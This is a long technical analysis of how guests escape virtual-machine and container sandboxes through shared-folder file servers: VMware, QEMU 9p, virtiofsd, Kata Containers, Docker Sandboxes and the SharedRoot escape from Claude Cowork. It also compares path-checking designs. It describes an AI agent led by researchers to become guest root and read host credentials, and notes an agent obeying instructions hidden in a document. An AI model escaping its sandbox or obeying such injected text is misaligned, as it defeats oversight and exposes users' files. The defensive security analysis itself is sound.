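A guest can exploit a path error only if the host shares a folder, because the guest escapes by directing the file server outside a folder it already shares. Core Security believed that VMware's server checked early on whether the list of shared folders was empty, and that this check blocked its attack when nothing was shared. Switching off sharing is therefore a sound defence against path errors, but the host and guest can then no longer use shared folders to exchange files.

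A memory error remains a risk as long as the guest can send requests to the faulty code. VMware's HGFS also handles dragging files between the host's desktop and the virtual machine's window. Huntress found that the attackers' tools used the drag-and-drop function rather than a shared folder. Even if a user had stopped sharing every folder, the vulnerable code could still have been running on the host.

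In May 2008 VMware called ESX and ESXi "architecturally immune" to its HGFS overflow because the host had no code to answer HGFS requests. By March 2025 ESXi was on the list of products affected by an HGFS flaw, so an administrator who still relied on the 2008 assurance would have been wrong about which code was on the host.

Both leaks required high privileges in the guest, but that requirement would offer little protection in a sandbox for agents. In Docker's sandbox, for example, an agent starts with administrator access, which an attacker elsewhere has to obtain first.

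VMware also changed its advice. In 2008 it told customers who could not update to disable shared folders. In 2024 it suggested turning off Bluetooth support and 3D acceleration as temporary protection against other flaws from Pwn2Own, but Security Affairs reported that VMware had no temporary fix for the HGFS leak. VMware listed no workaround for CVE-2025-22226, so customers had to install the patch even if they had never shared a folder.

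## Escapes through 9p and virtio-fs

QEMU's 9p file server runs inside the QEMU process, much as the file servers of VMware and VirtualBox run inside their hypervisors. The 9p server therefore has the same rights on the host as QEMU. Virtio-fs instead uses a separate file server program, virtiofsd, which an administrator can restrict without restricting QEMU.

This separation also created a new danger, because the original virtiofsd had to start as root, while QEMU can run as an ordinary user. A guest that exploited the 9p server would therefore typically gain an ordinary user's access to the host, but one that exploited virtiofsd might gain root access. The designers relied on virtiofsd to confine itself at startup. In 2026 it emerged that one widely used product had been running virtiofsd as root with that confinement switched off.

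### Symbolic links in 9p

A symbolic link in a shared folder is normally harmless if the guest follows it, but QEMU's 9p server sometimes followed links on the host, where they could lead outside the folder. According to MITRE's *CVE-2016-9602*, a privileged user in the guest could use this to reach files elsewhere on the host and might gain further rights there.

QEMU 2.9 fixed the flaw with a series of 29 patches, according to the MITRE record. The fix needed so many because opening, renaming, deleting and most other operations on a path can follow a link, and the developers had to repair them one by one.

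MITRE's record gives the flaw a score of 7.6 out of 10, while Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-9602* (2016) gives it 8.8. The lower score is based on a difficult attack by someone with high privileges in the guest, and the higher one on an easy attack by someone with low privileges, even though Ubuntu also describes the attacker as privileged. An agent that starts with root in its guest already meets the high-privilege condition, so the lower score understates the risk on that point.

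A second 9p flaw had the same effect and also required a privileged guest user. OSV's *CVE-2017-7471* (2018) scores it 9.0 and attributes it to faulty access control when the server handled files in the shared directory.

A third flaw had a milder effect. In one of its modes, QEMU's 9p server keeps the file ownership and permissions that the guest sees in separate metadata files. Launchpad's *CVE 2017-7493* describes a mistake in handling those files that let a guest user gain more rights inside the guest. A shared folder can therefore also weaken the boundary between an ordinary guest user and guest root, even when it doesn't allow an escape.

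### Device files

Linux presents hardware as files. Anyone who can open a disk's device file can read the disk's raw contents, regardless of the permissions on individual files, so Linux normally allows only root to create device files.

Like a link, a device file in a shared folder should be harmless because the guest's kernel interprets it, so it refers to the guest's hardware. But the original virtiofsd let guest root create a device file in the shared folder and then have the host open it, where it referred to the host's hardware. OSV's *CVE-2020-35517* (2021) scores the flaw 8.2 and describes it as letting a privileged guest user read and write host devices.

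Linux treats creating device files as a separate right, which a program can give up. When a colleague suggested on a public mailing list that virtiofsd should run without this right, Pandit (2021), a member of Red Hat's security team, replied in *CVE-2020-35517 QEMU* that virtiofsd already had an option for this but did not use it by default. Pandit was also unsure whether SELinux, which restricts what Linux programs may do, would have blocked the attack. QEMU's developers fixed the flaw by making virtiofsd refuse to open special files, which include device files.

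QEMU's older 9p server still had the same weakness two years later. QEMU's *9pfs*, the developers' explanation of the fix, notes that the 9p protocol does not define what a server should do when a client tries to open a special file. A well-behaved Linux guest would handle the file itself, but a malicious one could request that the host open it and so escape the shared folder. The 9p server now also refuses to open special files.

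The 9p version was less dangerous because it worked only in configurations that QEMU's developers consider unsafe, such as running QEMU as root and passing file ownership through to the host. OSV's *CVE-2023-2861* gives it a severity score of 6.0. A QEMU process run by an ordinary user cannot create device files, so in this case the file server was safer with QEMU's limited rights than with root's.

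### Flaws open to any guest user

Some flaws in virtiofsd could be exploited without root access in the guest. The first involved the number of open files. The host's kernel limits how many files all programs together can have open, and each file the guest opens in the shared folder counts toward that limit because virtiofsd opens the corresponding file on the host.

Virtiofsd's limit on open files was so high that a guest could use up all the open files available to the host. Hajnoczi (2020), in *[Virtio-fs] [PATCH v2 0/2] virtiofsd* explained that this could happen on machines with less than about 10 GB of memory, which included many laptops in 2020. Other programs on the host would then be unable to open files. This was denial of service rather than an escape, because the guest would not learn or change anything on the host.

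Virtiofsd now takes the host's total into account when it sets its default limit on open files, and administrators can choose a lower limit. OSV's *CVE-2020-10717* (2020) scores the flaw 6.5 and says that any guest user or process could exploit it. Red Hat's *Bug 1827808 (CVE-2020-10717)* (2020) rates it low and lists QEMU 5.0.1 as the fixed version. An agent could cause this problem without hostile intent, for instance by running a faulty program that opens thousands of files and never closes them.

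The second flaw gave new files the wrong group. On Linux, an administrator can mark a directory so that new files in it belong to the directory's group instead of their creator's. An executable file can carry a similar mark, which gives whoever runs it the rights of the file's group. The kernel normally removes that mark if the file's creator is not a member of the group.

When virtiofsd created a file for a guest user, it switched to that user's identity but kept its own additional group memberships. The host's kernel could therefore treat the guest user as a member of root's group. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0358*, an ordinary guest user could access anything in the guest that root's group can. A malicious user on the host might also run the file the guest user created to gain more privileges there.

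Ospire's *CVE-2022-0358* lists a severity of 7.8. Red Hat's *Bug 2044863 (CVE-2022-0358)*, which credits four outside researchers with reporting the flaw, describes the fix as having virtiofsd give up all its additional groups. As with device files, virtiofsd had a privilege it did not need, and the guest could use it.

### New flaws in old 9p code

QEMU still includes 9p, even though 9p's slow development was one reason for creating virtio-fs. In 2026 QEMU's maintainers fixed a series of flaws in it. Schoenebeck's *[PULL 0/7] 9p queue 2026-06-01* (2026) contained seven changes, one of which fixed a heap buffer overflow, the kind of memory error that VMware had in 2008. Four weeks later, Schoenebeck's *[PULL 00/23] 9p queue 2026-06-29* (2026) added another 23 changes.

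One of the June fixes, for CVE-2026-48004, was three lines long. Schoenebeck's *[PATCH] 9pfs* explains that one thread of the server could read a directory's path from memory while a rename in another thread was changing it. An ordinary guest user could cause a denial of service this way. The fix makes the first thread take a lock, so nothing can rename the directory in the meantime.

Two other flaws let a privileged guest make QEMU use excessive host memory. In the first, the server reserved memory for each extended attribute (a small piece of extra information attached to a file) that the guest had open, without limiting how many it could open. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-8348* (2026) traces this flaw to QEMU 0.14, released in 2011, and lists 11.0.3 and 10.0.12 as the fixed versions. The second, described in Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-9238* (2026), involved replies that list the contents of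 large directories.

Long use is good evidence that code is safe only if people have been looking hard for flaws in that particular code. Anthropic prefers standard parts because attackers have tested them for a long time. QEMU's 9p server is also a standard part, but the first flaw, a missing limit, went unfixed in it for about 15 years.

A 9p flaw published in August 2026 allowed requests to empty files in folders that the host shared as read-only. A request to open a file can include an instruction to empty it first, which the server should refuse on a read-only share. The instruction is a number, which differs between variants of 9p. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-63318* (2026) explains that the read-only check always used Linux's numbering. When a request used a different numbering, the check missed the instruction, but the server then translated the number correctly and emptied the host's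 file.

The check and the later operation interpreted the same bytes differently, as in VMware's 2008 path error. The 9p variant designed for Linux guests is unaffected because it uses Linux's own numbers. Amazon scores the flaw 6.5, and its fix for Amazon Linux 2 was still pending when it published its notice.

### Kata Containers and the research of 2020

A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let a program inside the container take over the host. Kata Containers, an open-source project, addresses this by running containers inside lightweight virtual machines. InfoconDB's *Escaping Virtualized Containers* (2020), the abstract of a conference talk, describes this as two layers of isolation. An attacker who breaks out of the container is still inside the virtual machine.

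In the talk, Yuval Avrahami of the security firm Palo Alto Networks showed how an attacker could get through both layers. The inner layer failed because of a flaw in Kata, CVE-2020-2023, that let containers reach the disk holding the guest's operating system. According to GCVE (2020), a malicious container could use this to run code in the guest and impersonate the program Kata uses to manage the guest.

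The outer layer failed because of a link. Kata's runtime, the host program that sets up the virtual machines, also makes each container's files available to the guest. Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-15250 · Kata Containers · Kata Containers* (2020) describes how a malicious guest could trick the runtime into mounting a container's files at any path on the host, which could let the attacker run code there. The entry gives this flaw, CVE-2020-2026, a severity score of 8.8 and lists versions 1.11.1 and 1.10.5 as fixed. PortSwigger's *Flaws also allow malicious actor to control all guest VMs* reported that an attacker could then compromise other users' guests.

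The runtime, not a file server, followed the link, so even a perfect file server would not have prevented this escape. Every host program that uses a path the guest can influence has to account for links.

A third flaw from that year concerned read-only folders. Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, lets users give a container a directory from the host. If the user made the directory read-only, Kata enforced this only inside the container, and the rest of the guest could still write to it. According to OSV's *CVE-2020-28914* (2020), which scores the flaw 7.1, a malicious guest could potentially modify or delete host files after a container breakout. Kata fixed the flaw in version 1.11.5.

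### Kata's settings in 2026

Kubernetes groups containers into pods. Whoever creates a pod can attach annotations, which are short text labels that can also carry settings. In Kata's default configuration, one annotation let the pod's creator add options to the command that started virtiofsd.

Those options could change virtiofsd's export root from a directory set aside for the pod to the host's entire file system. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-44210 Detail*, the pod's creator could then use another setting, which was open by default, to help read or write any file on the host. The mistake was to let an untrusted person choose the options. Virtiofsd served exactly the directory that the options specified, so no check inside it would have helped.

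Kata fixed the flaw in version 3.31.0. The CVE record that GCVE (2026) reproduces cites Kata's advisory as confirmation. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 5.8, or medium, but Red Hat's *Bug 2506563 (CVE-2026-44210)* (2026) rates it high. The score is based on no damage to the vulnerable system and serious damage to other systems, presumably because the scorers treated the host as another system. Red Hat's rating is more useful for a cloud company that lets strangers create pods. In an organisation where every pod's creator already administers the host, the flaw would give them no new privileges.

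The other flaw fixed in 3.31.0 was in Kata's newer runtime, which is written in Rust. In one configuration, this runtime started virtiofsd as root and switched off both the sandbox that limits which files virtiofsd can see and the filter that limits its system calls. *CVE-2026-47243*, which Bombo (2026) wrote for Kata's vulnerability team, explains that guest root could then bypass the guest's normal file-sharing driver and have virtiofsd create symbolic links, owned by the host's root user, in sensitive places on the host.

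The ability to create a link is dangerous because programs that run as root rely on files in known places, and a link in one of those places can change what they use. The advisory's title describes an escape from guest root to host root. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) rates the vulnerability 9.2, or critical.

This could happen only because virtiofsd accepted a destination outside the shared folder and was running without the confinement that should have made such a mistake harmless.

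Even after an update to 3.31.0, another annotation let a pod's creator choose which configuration file the runtime loaded. That file determines which programs the runtime starts as the hypervisor and virtiofsd, so a malicious file could make the host run the attacker's program as root. *Vulnerability in Kata Containers runtimes (both rust and go) (CVE-2026-50540)* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the Kata team's warning. The attacker needed permission to create a pod with that annotation, and also needed to have a configuration file where the host's runtime could access it.

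This flaw affected both of Kata's runtimes up to version 3.32.0 and was fixed in version 4.0.0. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-50540* lists its severity as 9.6. Kata's team suggested ignoring the annotation by default or accepting only files from trusted directories. The first fix had dealt with one dangerous setting, but pod creators could still control privileged programs on the host through another.

News of these flaws spread slowly. Version 3.31.0, which fixed both the confinement flaw and the flaw in virtiofsd's options, was already available when Bombo announced the confinement flaw on 21 May 2026. OSV dates its entry on the confinement flaw to 7 August, and NVD published its entry on the options flaw on 23 July. An administrator who relied on those two databases would have learned of these two flaws at least two months after the fixed version came out. The Kata team had agreed with the maintainers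 of Linux distributions to disclose the configuration-file flaw on 20 July, but through an oversight nobody posted the details to the usual public mailing list until late August.

Cloud Native Now's *Rust Rewrite Readies Kata Containers for Agent Sandboxing* presents version 4.0 as a way to isolate AI agents, and Open Source Watch reports that this release makes the Rust runtime the default. A new installation of 4.0 includes the fixes for all three flaws, but a sandbox built on an earlier release in the spring of 2026 may not.

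Kata has also exposed a host's storage without any shared folder. OSV's *CVE-2026-24054* (2026), which has a score of 8.8, describes a flaw in which a malformed or empty container image could cause Kata to attach one of the host's disks to the virtual machine. Kata 3.26.0 fixed the flaw.

### What an attacker needed

| Starting point | Flaws | Worst reported effect on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user in the guest | CVE-2020-10717, CVE-2026-48004 | Denial of service |
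| Ordinary user in the guest | CVE-2022-0358 | A malicious host user may gain rights |
| Guest root | CVE-2026-8348, CVE-2026-9238 | Excessive memory use |
| Guest root | CVE-2016-9602, CVE-2017-7471 | Access to files outside the shared folder |
| Guest root | CVE-2020-35517, CVE-2023-2861 | Access through device files |
| Guest root | CVE-2026-47243 | Control of the host as root |
| Control of the guest | CVE-2020-2026 | Attacker's code runs on the host |
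| Permission to create a pod | CVE-2026-44210, CVE-2026-50540 | Access to every file, or control as root |

In QEMU's two file servers, every flaw that gave access to host files outside the shared folder required root in the guest. The read-only flaw of August 2026 may not have required root, because Amazon scored it as needing few privileges, but it affected only files the host had already shared.

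Running an agent as an ordinary guest user would therefore have blocked most of the serious attacks, as long as the agent could not become root. However, agents often need administrator access to install software. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24834* describes a Kata flaw, fixed in 3.27.0, that let a container's user run code as root in the virtual machine. Kata's developers believed that the flaw did not affect the host's security, but it gave attackers the root access in the guest that many of the flaws in the table require.

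Root access inside the guest does not help an agent exploit the two flaws that depend on creating a pod. Normally a developer or an automated service creates the pod, and the agent only works inside it. But if one agent starts sandboxes for others, it may need permission to create pods, and the operator would then have to decide which annotations it may set. For anyone who could not update at once, the Kata team recommended a policy that rejects any pod with the dangerous configuration annotation.

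## Escapes from Claude Cowork and Docker Sandboxes in 2026

The flaws in Kata mattered most to organisations that run containers on servers. In 2026, file shares also allowed escapes from two products that people use to contain agents on their own computers. Security researchers disclosed the escape from Claude Cowork in July, and Docker disclosed the one from its sandboxes in September. Both affected Macs.

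Cowork's virtual machine could access far more of the Mac than the folder the user connected, and only permissions inside the guest kept the agent out of the rest. Docker shared the right folder, but a guest could make the file server reach files outside it. The companies responded very differently, largely because they disagree about which limits must still hold after an agent becomes root in the guest.

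### SharedRoot

On 23 July 2026, the security firm Accomplish AI published details of an escape from Cowork that it named SharedRoot. Its researchers connected one folder to a new local session and sent Claude one short message. Oren Yomtov, the firm's principal security researcher, told the security news site The Hacker News that the agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac "with no permission prompt anywhere."

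The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains how the agent could reach files on the host Mac. Cowork's virtual machine shared the host's file system through a writable virtio-fs mount that only the guest's root user was supposed to access. Commands in a session ran as an ordinary guest user, but a flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let that user become root. The agent could then open any file that the person logged in to the Mac could open, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

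None of this required a mistake in the file server, which served the directory specified in its configuration. Kata's virtiofsd did the same when a pod's creator pointed it at the host's entire file system, but there an untrusted person had to change the setting, while in Cowork the wide share was part of the product. If Ana had used Cowork on a Mac and connected only her website folder, the export root would still have been the Mac's whole file system.

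Users can connect more folders partway through a session, and Anthropic may have shared the whole disk with the virtual machine to avoid adding a new share each time. This is a guess, but it would explain why a company that had thought carefully about file access relied on the guest system to control which folders the agent could see.

Other limits would have failed too. An employer's list of permitted folders controls what a user can connect, so it would not have restrained an agent that was already root and could access the whole disk. A folder the user connected as read-only was presumably writable through the larger share.

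The escape also got around Anthropic's precautions with credentials. Anthropic had written that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated", so Cowork leaves the user's login in the Mac's keychain. But developers' tools often store SSH keys and cloud credentials in ordinary files in the home folder. Once the virtual machine could read that folder, those credentials were effectively inside the sandbox.

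According to Accomplish AI, about 500,000 users could have been attacked. Techzine reports that this is the firm's estimate of how many people ran Cowork locally on macOS before Anthropic's update. The only escape The Next Web describes is the researchers' own.

The researchers also wrote the message that started the agent. Their test shows that an agent can carry out such an escape from start to finish, but it is little evidence of whether one would try without being told to. An attacker might not need access to the user's keyboard, though. In the earlier theft of files from a Cowork workspace, Claude followed instructions hidden in a document.

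*Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026), an article on the security company Secure.com's website, counts one kernel bug and four gaps in Cowork's design. Accomplish AI believed that fixing any one of these would have stopped the escape. This is plausible, since each step depended on the one before, but some fixes would have lasted longer than others. Repairing the kernel closes one way of becoming root, but somebody may find another. If Cowork had shared only the connected folder, an agent with root in the guest would have been confined to that folder, however it became root.

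### What Anthropic had said in May

In May, two months before SharedRoot, Anthropic described how it contains Claude. It named the two folders that Cowork mounts and added that "nothing else on the host is visible." If the wide share already existed then, this was true for an ordinary user in the guest but false for guest root. Anthropic was describing the first version of Cowork, so the wide share may have been added later, for instance when the company moved the agent loop to the host. Either way, a customer who relied on the description in July had the wrong idea of what a compromised agent could reach.

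According to the same account, only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive an agent with root, and Anthropic kept the other four "deliberately minimal because the outer layers carry the rest." But SharedRoot showed that, for the Mac's files, a permission inside the guest was the main limit confining the agent to one folder, and no outer layer applied the same limit.

Anthropic's comparison of its products lists the hypervisor and vsock, a channel for messages between host and guest, as the protections around Cowork's mounted workspace. The published descriptions of SharedRoot do not involve breaking either. 9to5Mac reported that the researchers had got past both the virtual machine and the restriction to permitted folders. The hypervisor technically worked as intended, but this makes no difference to the Mac's owner, because the agent got out through a share that the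 hypervisor had been set up to provide.

SharedRoot also complicates Anthropic's advice to rely on standard parts. Both the Linux kernel, which is about as standard and heavily tested as software gets, and Anthropic's own decision about what to share failed. A well-tested component can still be a poor choice for a particular job, and the Linux kernel has never been very good at stopping a determined local user from becoming root.

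Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, had praised the May account as a "fantastic overview". Willison usually complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Although Anthropic's account was unusually frank about past failures, nothing in it would have led readers to expect SharedRoot. Detailed documentation helps outsiders find the right questions, but someone still has to become root in the guest and check for flaws.

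A company whose employees used Cowork might also have struggled to tell whether an escape had happened. Many companies install security software that monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour, but Anthropic acknowledges that this software cannot see inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears on the host as a single opaque process. The software would not detect an agent becoming root in the guest, and the reads and writes that followed would presumably appear to come from the virtual machine, which is supposed to read and write files. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic says that this is not the same as live monitoring.

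### Anthropic's response, and whether it fixed local sessions

Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative", a label companies use for reports they find useful but don't think need a fix. Anthropic reasoned that the kernel flaw was still within a 30-day window and that the other points were defence in depth, meaning extra protection behind a main barrier.

The first reason is fair for the kernel, because any company needs some time to install newly published fixes to other people's software. The 30 days are presumably a period for doing this, during which the company does not accept reports that a fix is missing. Linux's developers fixed the flaw in mid-June, according to InternetUA's *Claude несподівано отримав повний доступ до Mac* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. If the 30 days began then, they ended about a week before Accomplish AI published.

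The next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default. The Next Web notes that this avoids the local escape, because the agent's code no longer runs on the user's Mac. The change was probably the quickest way to protect the most people, although users' complaints about the local virtual machine gave Anthropic other reasons to make it.

Published accounts conflict on what happened to people who kept using local sessions:

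- Wynne, in *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork*, quotes The Hacker News as writing that about 500,000 users were affected "prior to it being patched".
- OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, likewise has users exposed until Anthropic addressed the issue.
- The Next Web, also citing The Hacker News, reports that Anthropic issued no direct fix and that local users remained exposed. InternetUA agrees.
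- Fadilpašić calls the problem partially mitigated.

Both versions go back to the same article in The Hacker News, so the number of outlets repeating each one is weak evidence. The more detailed accounts are more convincing. They agree that Anthropic changed the default, and neither The Next Web nor InternetUA reports that the company narrowed the share. "Patched" may refer to the kernel flaw or to the new default.

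Updating the guest's kernel would stop the attack that Accomplish AI demonstrated, but if the wide share is still there, another flaw of the same kind would expose the Mac again. This still matters to organisations because Team and Enterprise customers can run local sessions. Before allowing them, an administrator should ask Anthropic which host directories the virtual machine can reach as root, which is more useful than asking whether SharedRoot was fixed.

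For people who stayed with local sessions, InternetUA lists several measures that restrict the requests that programs in the guest can make to its kernel, and one that confines Cowork's background program there. These make it harder to become root or to use the mount, but an agent with root could try to undo them. Another recommendation was to give the virtual machine read-only access to individual folders instead of access to the whole system. This restriction would still hold after the agent became root, provided that the host enforced it.

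Few of the office workers who use Cowork could reconfigure a Linux kernel inside a hidden virtual machine, so their security depends on the settings Anthropic ships.

### A deleted file and a stored path

Docker announced the flaw in Docker Sandboxes, CVE-2026-77179, on 15 September 2026. The flaw was in the virtio-fs file server that runs on the Mac, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026). Malicious code in the virtual machine could read or change files on the host outside the project folder, with the rights of the account that runs the virtual machine. On a personal Mac, that is normally the user's own account. Docker warned that the attacker might also be able to run code on the host.

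The cause was the way the server handled deleted files. On Unix-like systems such as macOS and Linux, deleting a file removes its name, but a program that has the file open can keep using it. Many programs depend on this for temporary files, so a file server has to support it for the guest too. When Docker's server had to reopen a deleted file, it used a path it had stored earlier and followed any symbolic links in that path. A guest could replace one of the path's directories with a link, so that the path led out of the shared folder.

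The server treated a path that was safe when stored as if it would stay safe. VirtualBox's developers had made much the same assumption before 2017. They judged a path by its text and did not allow for folders moving. An attacker needed two guests sharing a writable folder to exploit VirtualBox's flaw, but only one guest to exploit Docker's.

It was also easier to exploit than most of the flaws in QEMU's file servers. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026), Docker scored its severity at 9.4 out of 10 and rated the attack as simple, with no privileges or user action required. An ordinary user in the guest could therefore presumably carry it out, whereas SharedRoot and the QEMU flaws that exposed files outside the shared folder all required guest root. The score is Docker's own, but a company has little incentive to exaggerate a flaw in its product.

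Docker's documentation had stated since March that the sandbox does not follow symbolic links leading outside the workspace. That may well have been true of ordinary requests, but it was false for one unusual operation, and an attacker needs only one. Such a guarantee holds only if it covers every operation the file server supports, including those its developers rarely think about. QEMU's developers had run into the same difficulty when they stopped their 9p server from following links.

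The Docker flaw affected versions from 0.28.0 up to, but not including, 0.42.0. Docker released 0.42.0 on 7 September, eight days before it announced the flaw, so users who updated promptly had the fix before the details were public. In 2008, VMware's customers had to wait for a fix after the details of a flaw became public. Docker reported no attacks. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation, and by 16 September it had not added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

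Docker advised people who could not update to use clone mode, in which the agent edits a private copy of the project, and to avoid adding writable shared folders. The advice makes sense because a guest that cannot change a shared folder cannot replace a directory in it with a link. But clone mode works only for projects kept in Git, so someone whose agent was sorting a downloads folder would have had to update or stop using the agent for that task.

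The release also fixed a check-then-use race in another part of the host software. By mid-November, stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* listed 12 vulnerabilities in the product for 2026, of which CVE-2026-77179 had the highest score. The list is long partly because people are looking for vulnerabilities and the company publishes what it learns, but several of the other entries also involve links or host paths.

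Docker was still correcting assumptions about stored paths in November. According to its release notes, version 0.53.0 compares a restarted sandbox's shares with the original host directories and rejects records that do not match. From version 0.54.0, a sandbox will not start with a mount whose saved source now leads to a different directory, and the user has to remove the mount and mount the intended directory again. Neither note mentions an escape. Both changes address the same weakness as the September fix, which is that a path may lead to a different directory after the user has approved it.

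### Do the limits have to hold against guest root?

Docker's agents can act as root whenever they need to, so Docker writes that the hypervisor boundary "is the isolation control, not in-VM privilege separation." On this view, an agent that becomes root has not breached the isolation. If Docker had shared a Mac's whole disk and hidden it only from ordinary guest users, every agent would have had access to it from the start.

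Docker says that in clone mode, even an agent with full root inside the virtual machine cannot modify the user's repository. Wording the claim this way is useful because it specifies the most powerful attacker the company has in mind. Outsiders can test the claim by becoming root and trying to modify the repository.

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's response to SharedRoot. The attack depended on a serious flaw in third-party software that its developers had already fixed, so an up-to-date guest would have stopped it. No company can promise that its product will stay safe however many other parts fail, and one that treated every missing second barrier as a vulnerability would have less time for flaws that attackers could use immediately. Anthropic also did not give Claude root in Cowork. Such barriers inside the guest are worth having, because many QEMU flaws required guest root.

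The term "defence in depth" suits an additional barrier behind one that already protects the user, so it is a poor description of limiting the share to the connected folder. Cowork had only one effective barrier between an ordinary guest user and the Mac's files, the guest's permissions, and no other barrier remained when those failed. Limiting the share would have supplied the main barrier that Anthropic's own account led readers to expect.

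The guest's kernel is also a poor main barrier, because the agent runs whatever code it likes directly on top of it and can keep trying to break it. Anthropic says it designed Cowork for the possibility that Claude will at some point behave in a misaligned way, that is, against what its developers and users want. A misaligned agent, or one under an attacker's control, might well try to become root. The designers of virtio-fs planned for untrusted guests from the start, so sharing a whole disk over it and relying on the guest to hide most of the files goes against their assumptions.

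Anthropic's position is stronger in an earlier dispute. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Armadin, another security firm, told Anthropic on 20 March about a way to run commands as root inside Cowork's sandbox and a second flaw that removed the sandbox's network restrictions. Armadin tested this on Windows. Anthropic replied four days later that the report did not qualify, because the attacker would already need to be running code on the host.

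That objection is sound if the concern is the user's files. Someone who can run programs as Ana can already read what Ana can read, and gains little by entering her virtual machine. The objection does not apply to SharedRoot, where the attack began inside the guest, with code the sandbox was meant to contain. Still, Armadin's report gave Anthropic a reason to check what guest root could reach. Four months later, Accomplish AI showed that guest root could reach nearly everything on a Mac.

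Whether a company accepts responsibility for guest root also affects what its customers can find out. Because Docker treated its flaw as a vulnerability, the flaw has a CVE number, a range of affected versions and a version that fixes it, so an administrator can quickly check a fleet of laptops. The CVE number associated with SharedRoot is for a flaw in the Linux kernel. InternetUA gives that flaw's severity as 7.8, a score for a local user becoming root on a Linux system. An administrator who saw only that entry would have had no reason to connect it with the files on an employee's Mac. An advisory that named a fixed version would have made it much easier to clear up the confusion over whether Anthropic had "patched" Cowork.

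Docker therefore has the better rule, at least for access to host files. Root in the guest should have access only to what the user agreed to share from the host, and any permissions inside the guest should be an extra layer of protection. Following this rule should be easy in principle, since the host can share less.

Limiting the share to the right folder is a sound principle, but its protection depends entirely on the host's file server keeping every request inside that folder, including a request for a file that no longer has a name. Docker's sandboxes on the Mac followed this principle, yet until September a guest could escape them without a kernel flaw and apparently without root. Cowork's agent had to become root before it could escape.

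## Whether safer file servers would end the escapes

Flaws in file servers have repeatedly let guests reach files outside the shared folder. One explanation is that these were ordinary bugs, which better engineering can remove. Another is that the design makes such flaws likely, because a program with the rights of the user, or even of root, acts on paths that an untrusted guest can choose and rearrange. Fixing one flaw would then leave the cause of others in place.

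Bugs are a good explanation for the individual escapes, since most involved an identifiable mistake and some of the fixes were tiny. A design problem better explains why the escapes recur across products. Different companies wrote the file servers of VMware, VirtualBox, QEMU and Docker at different times, and all four let a guest's path lead out of the shared folder.

Samba, a program that shares folders over a network, has had the same trouble for longer. In 2000 a user complained that someone could replace a file with a link in the gap between Samba checking the file's name and opening it. The Samba developer Allison replied in *BUG* (2000) that the developers had known about this "since the code was written", and that Samba's settings for links were a convenience and had never been a security feature. Two decades later, Allison was writing a fix for CVE-2021-20316, a flaw in which the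 same kind of gap let Samba create a directory in the wrong place. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, called the flaw hard to fix because operating systems share no easy way to check a path and then safely act on it.

LWN's readers argued over a claim that pathnames are now "utterly broken in POSIX", the standard that Unix-like systems follow. One reader thought this was an exaggeration, since most applications never need to know whether a path stays within one part of the file system. khim (2022), in *The trouble with symbolic links*, replied that by this reasoning a car without wheels or an engine isn't broken, because horses can still pull it. The first reader may be right about most applications, but a file server's main job is to keep paths within one part of the file system.

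### One link, three file servers

Suppose a file server receives a request for `images/logo.png` in Ana's website folder. Code in the guest replaces the directory `site/images` with a link to `/home/ana/Pictures`, which also contains a `logo.png`. The result depends on how the server checks the path and when the link appears.

| How the server checks the path | The link is there before the request | The link appears just after the check |
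|---|---|---|
| Looks at the text of the path | Opens Ana's picture | Opens Ana's picture |
| Works out where the path leads, then opens it by name | Refuses | Opens Ana's picture |
| Has the kernel open it without leaving the folder | Refuses | There is no separate check to exploit |

The path `/home/ana/site/images/logo.png` begins with the right folder and contains no `..`, so it passes a check of its text. Developers still write such checks. releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-49238* describes one in Multipass, Canonical's tool for running virtual machines. The tool's file server ran as root on the host and compared only the beginning of each path with the permitted one, so a root user in the virtual machine could get past the check. Canonical fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.4, in version 1.16.3.

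A server that checks where the path leads will detect a link that is already there. But if it then opens the file by name, the kernel follows the path again from the start, and `images` may have changed since the check. Docker made this mistake in a relay that connects guests to sockets, the file system entries that programs on one computer use to exchange messages. According to stack.watch, the relay confirmed that a socket was inside the workspace and later reconnected to it by name, so a guest could redirect the relay to a socket elsewhere on the host.

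Unix-like systems have an older protection, an option that makes opening a file fail if the file is a link. It covers only the last name in the path, as Lendecke explains in *Symlink Races* (2025). The option would not help here because `images` is the link and `logo.png` is an ordinary file.

The third server uses openat2, a Linux system call. The server gives the kernel an open directory and a path to follow from there. With the option RESOLVE_BENEATH, the call fails if any step leads outside that directory, according to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*. The kernel enforces this rule as it follows the path to open the file. If the guest swaps `images` mid-request, the kernel either reaches the original directory, which is inside the folder, or encounters the link and rejects the request.

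A related option, RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, treats the shared folder as the top of the file system. The kernel would then look for `/home/ana/Pictures` inside `site`, where it would normally find nothing.

openat2 also handles directories that move during a request, which is how two guests could escape VirtualBox's shared folders. If the kernel can't verify that a `..` stayed inside the folder, it returns an error and the server can try again. VirtualBox's developers could not have used openat2 in 2017, because it first appeared in Linux 5.6, released in 2020. Even operating system developers have found this kind of guarantee hard to provide. FreeBSD had a similar option earlier, but a bug made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 introduced a replacement modelled on Linux's.

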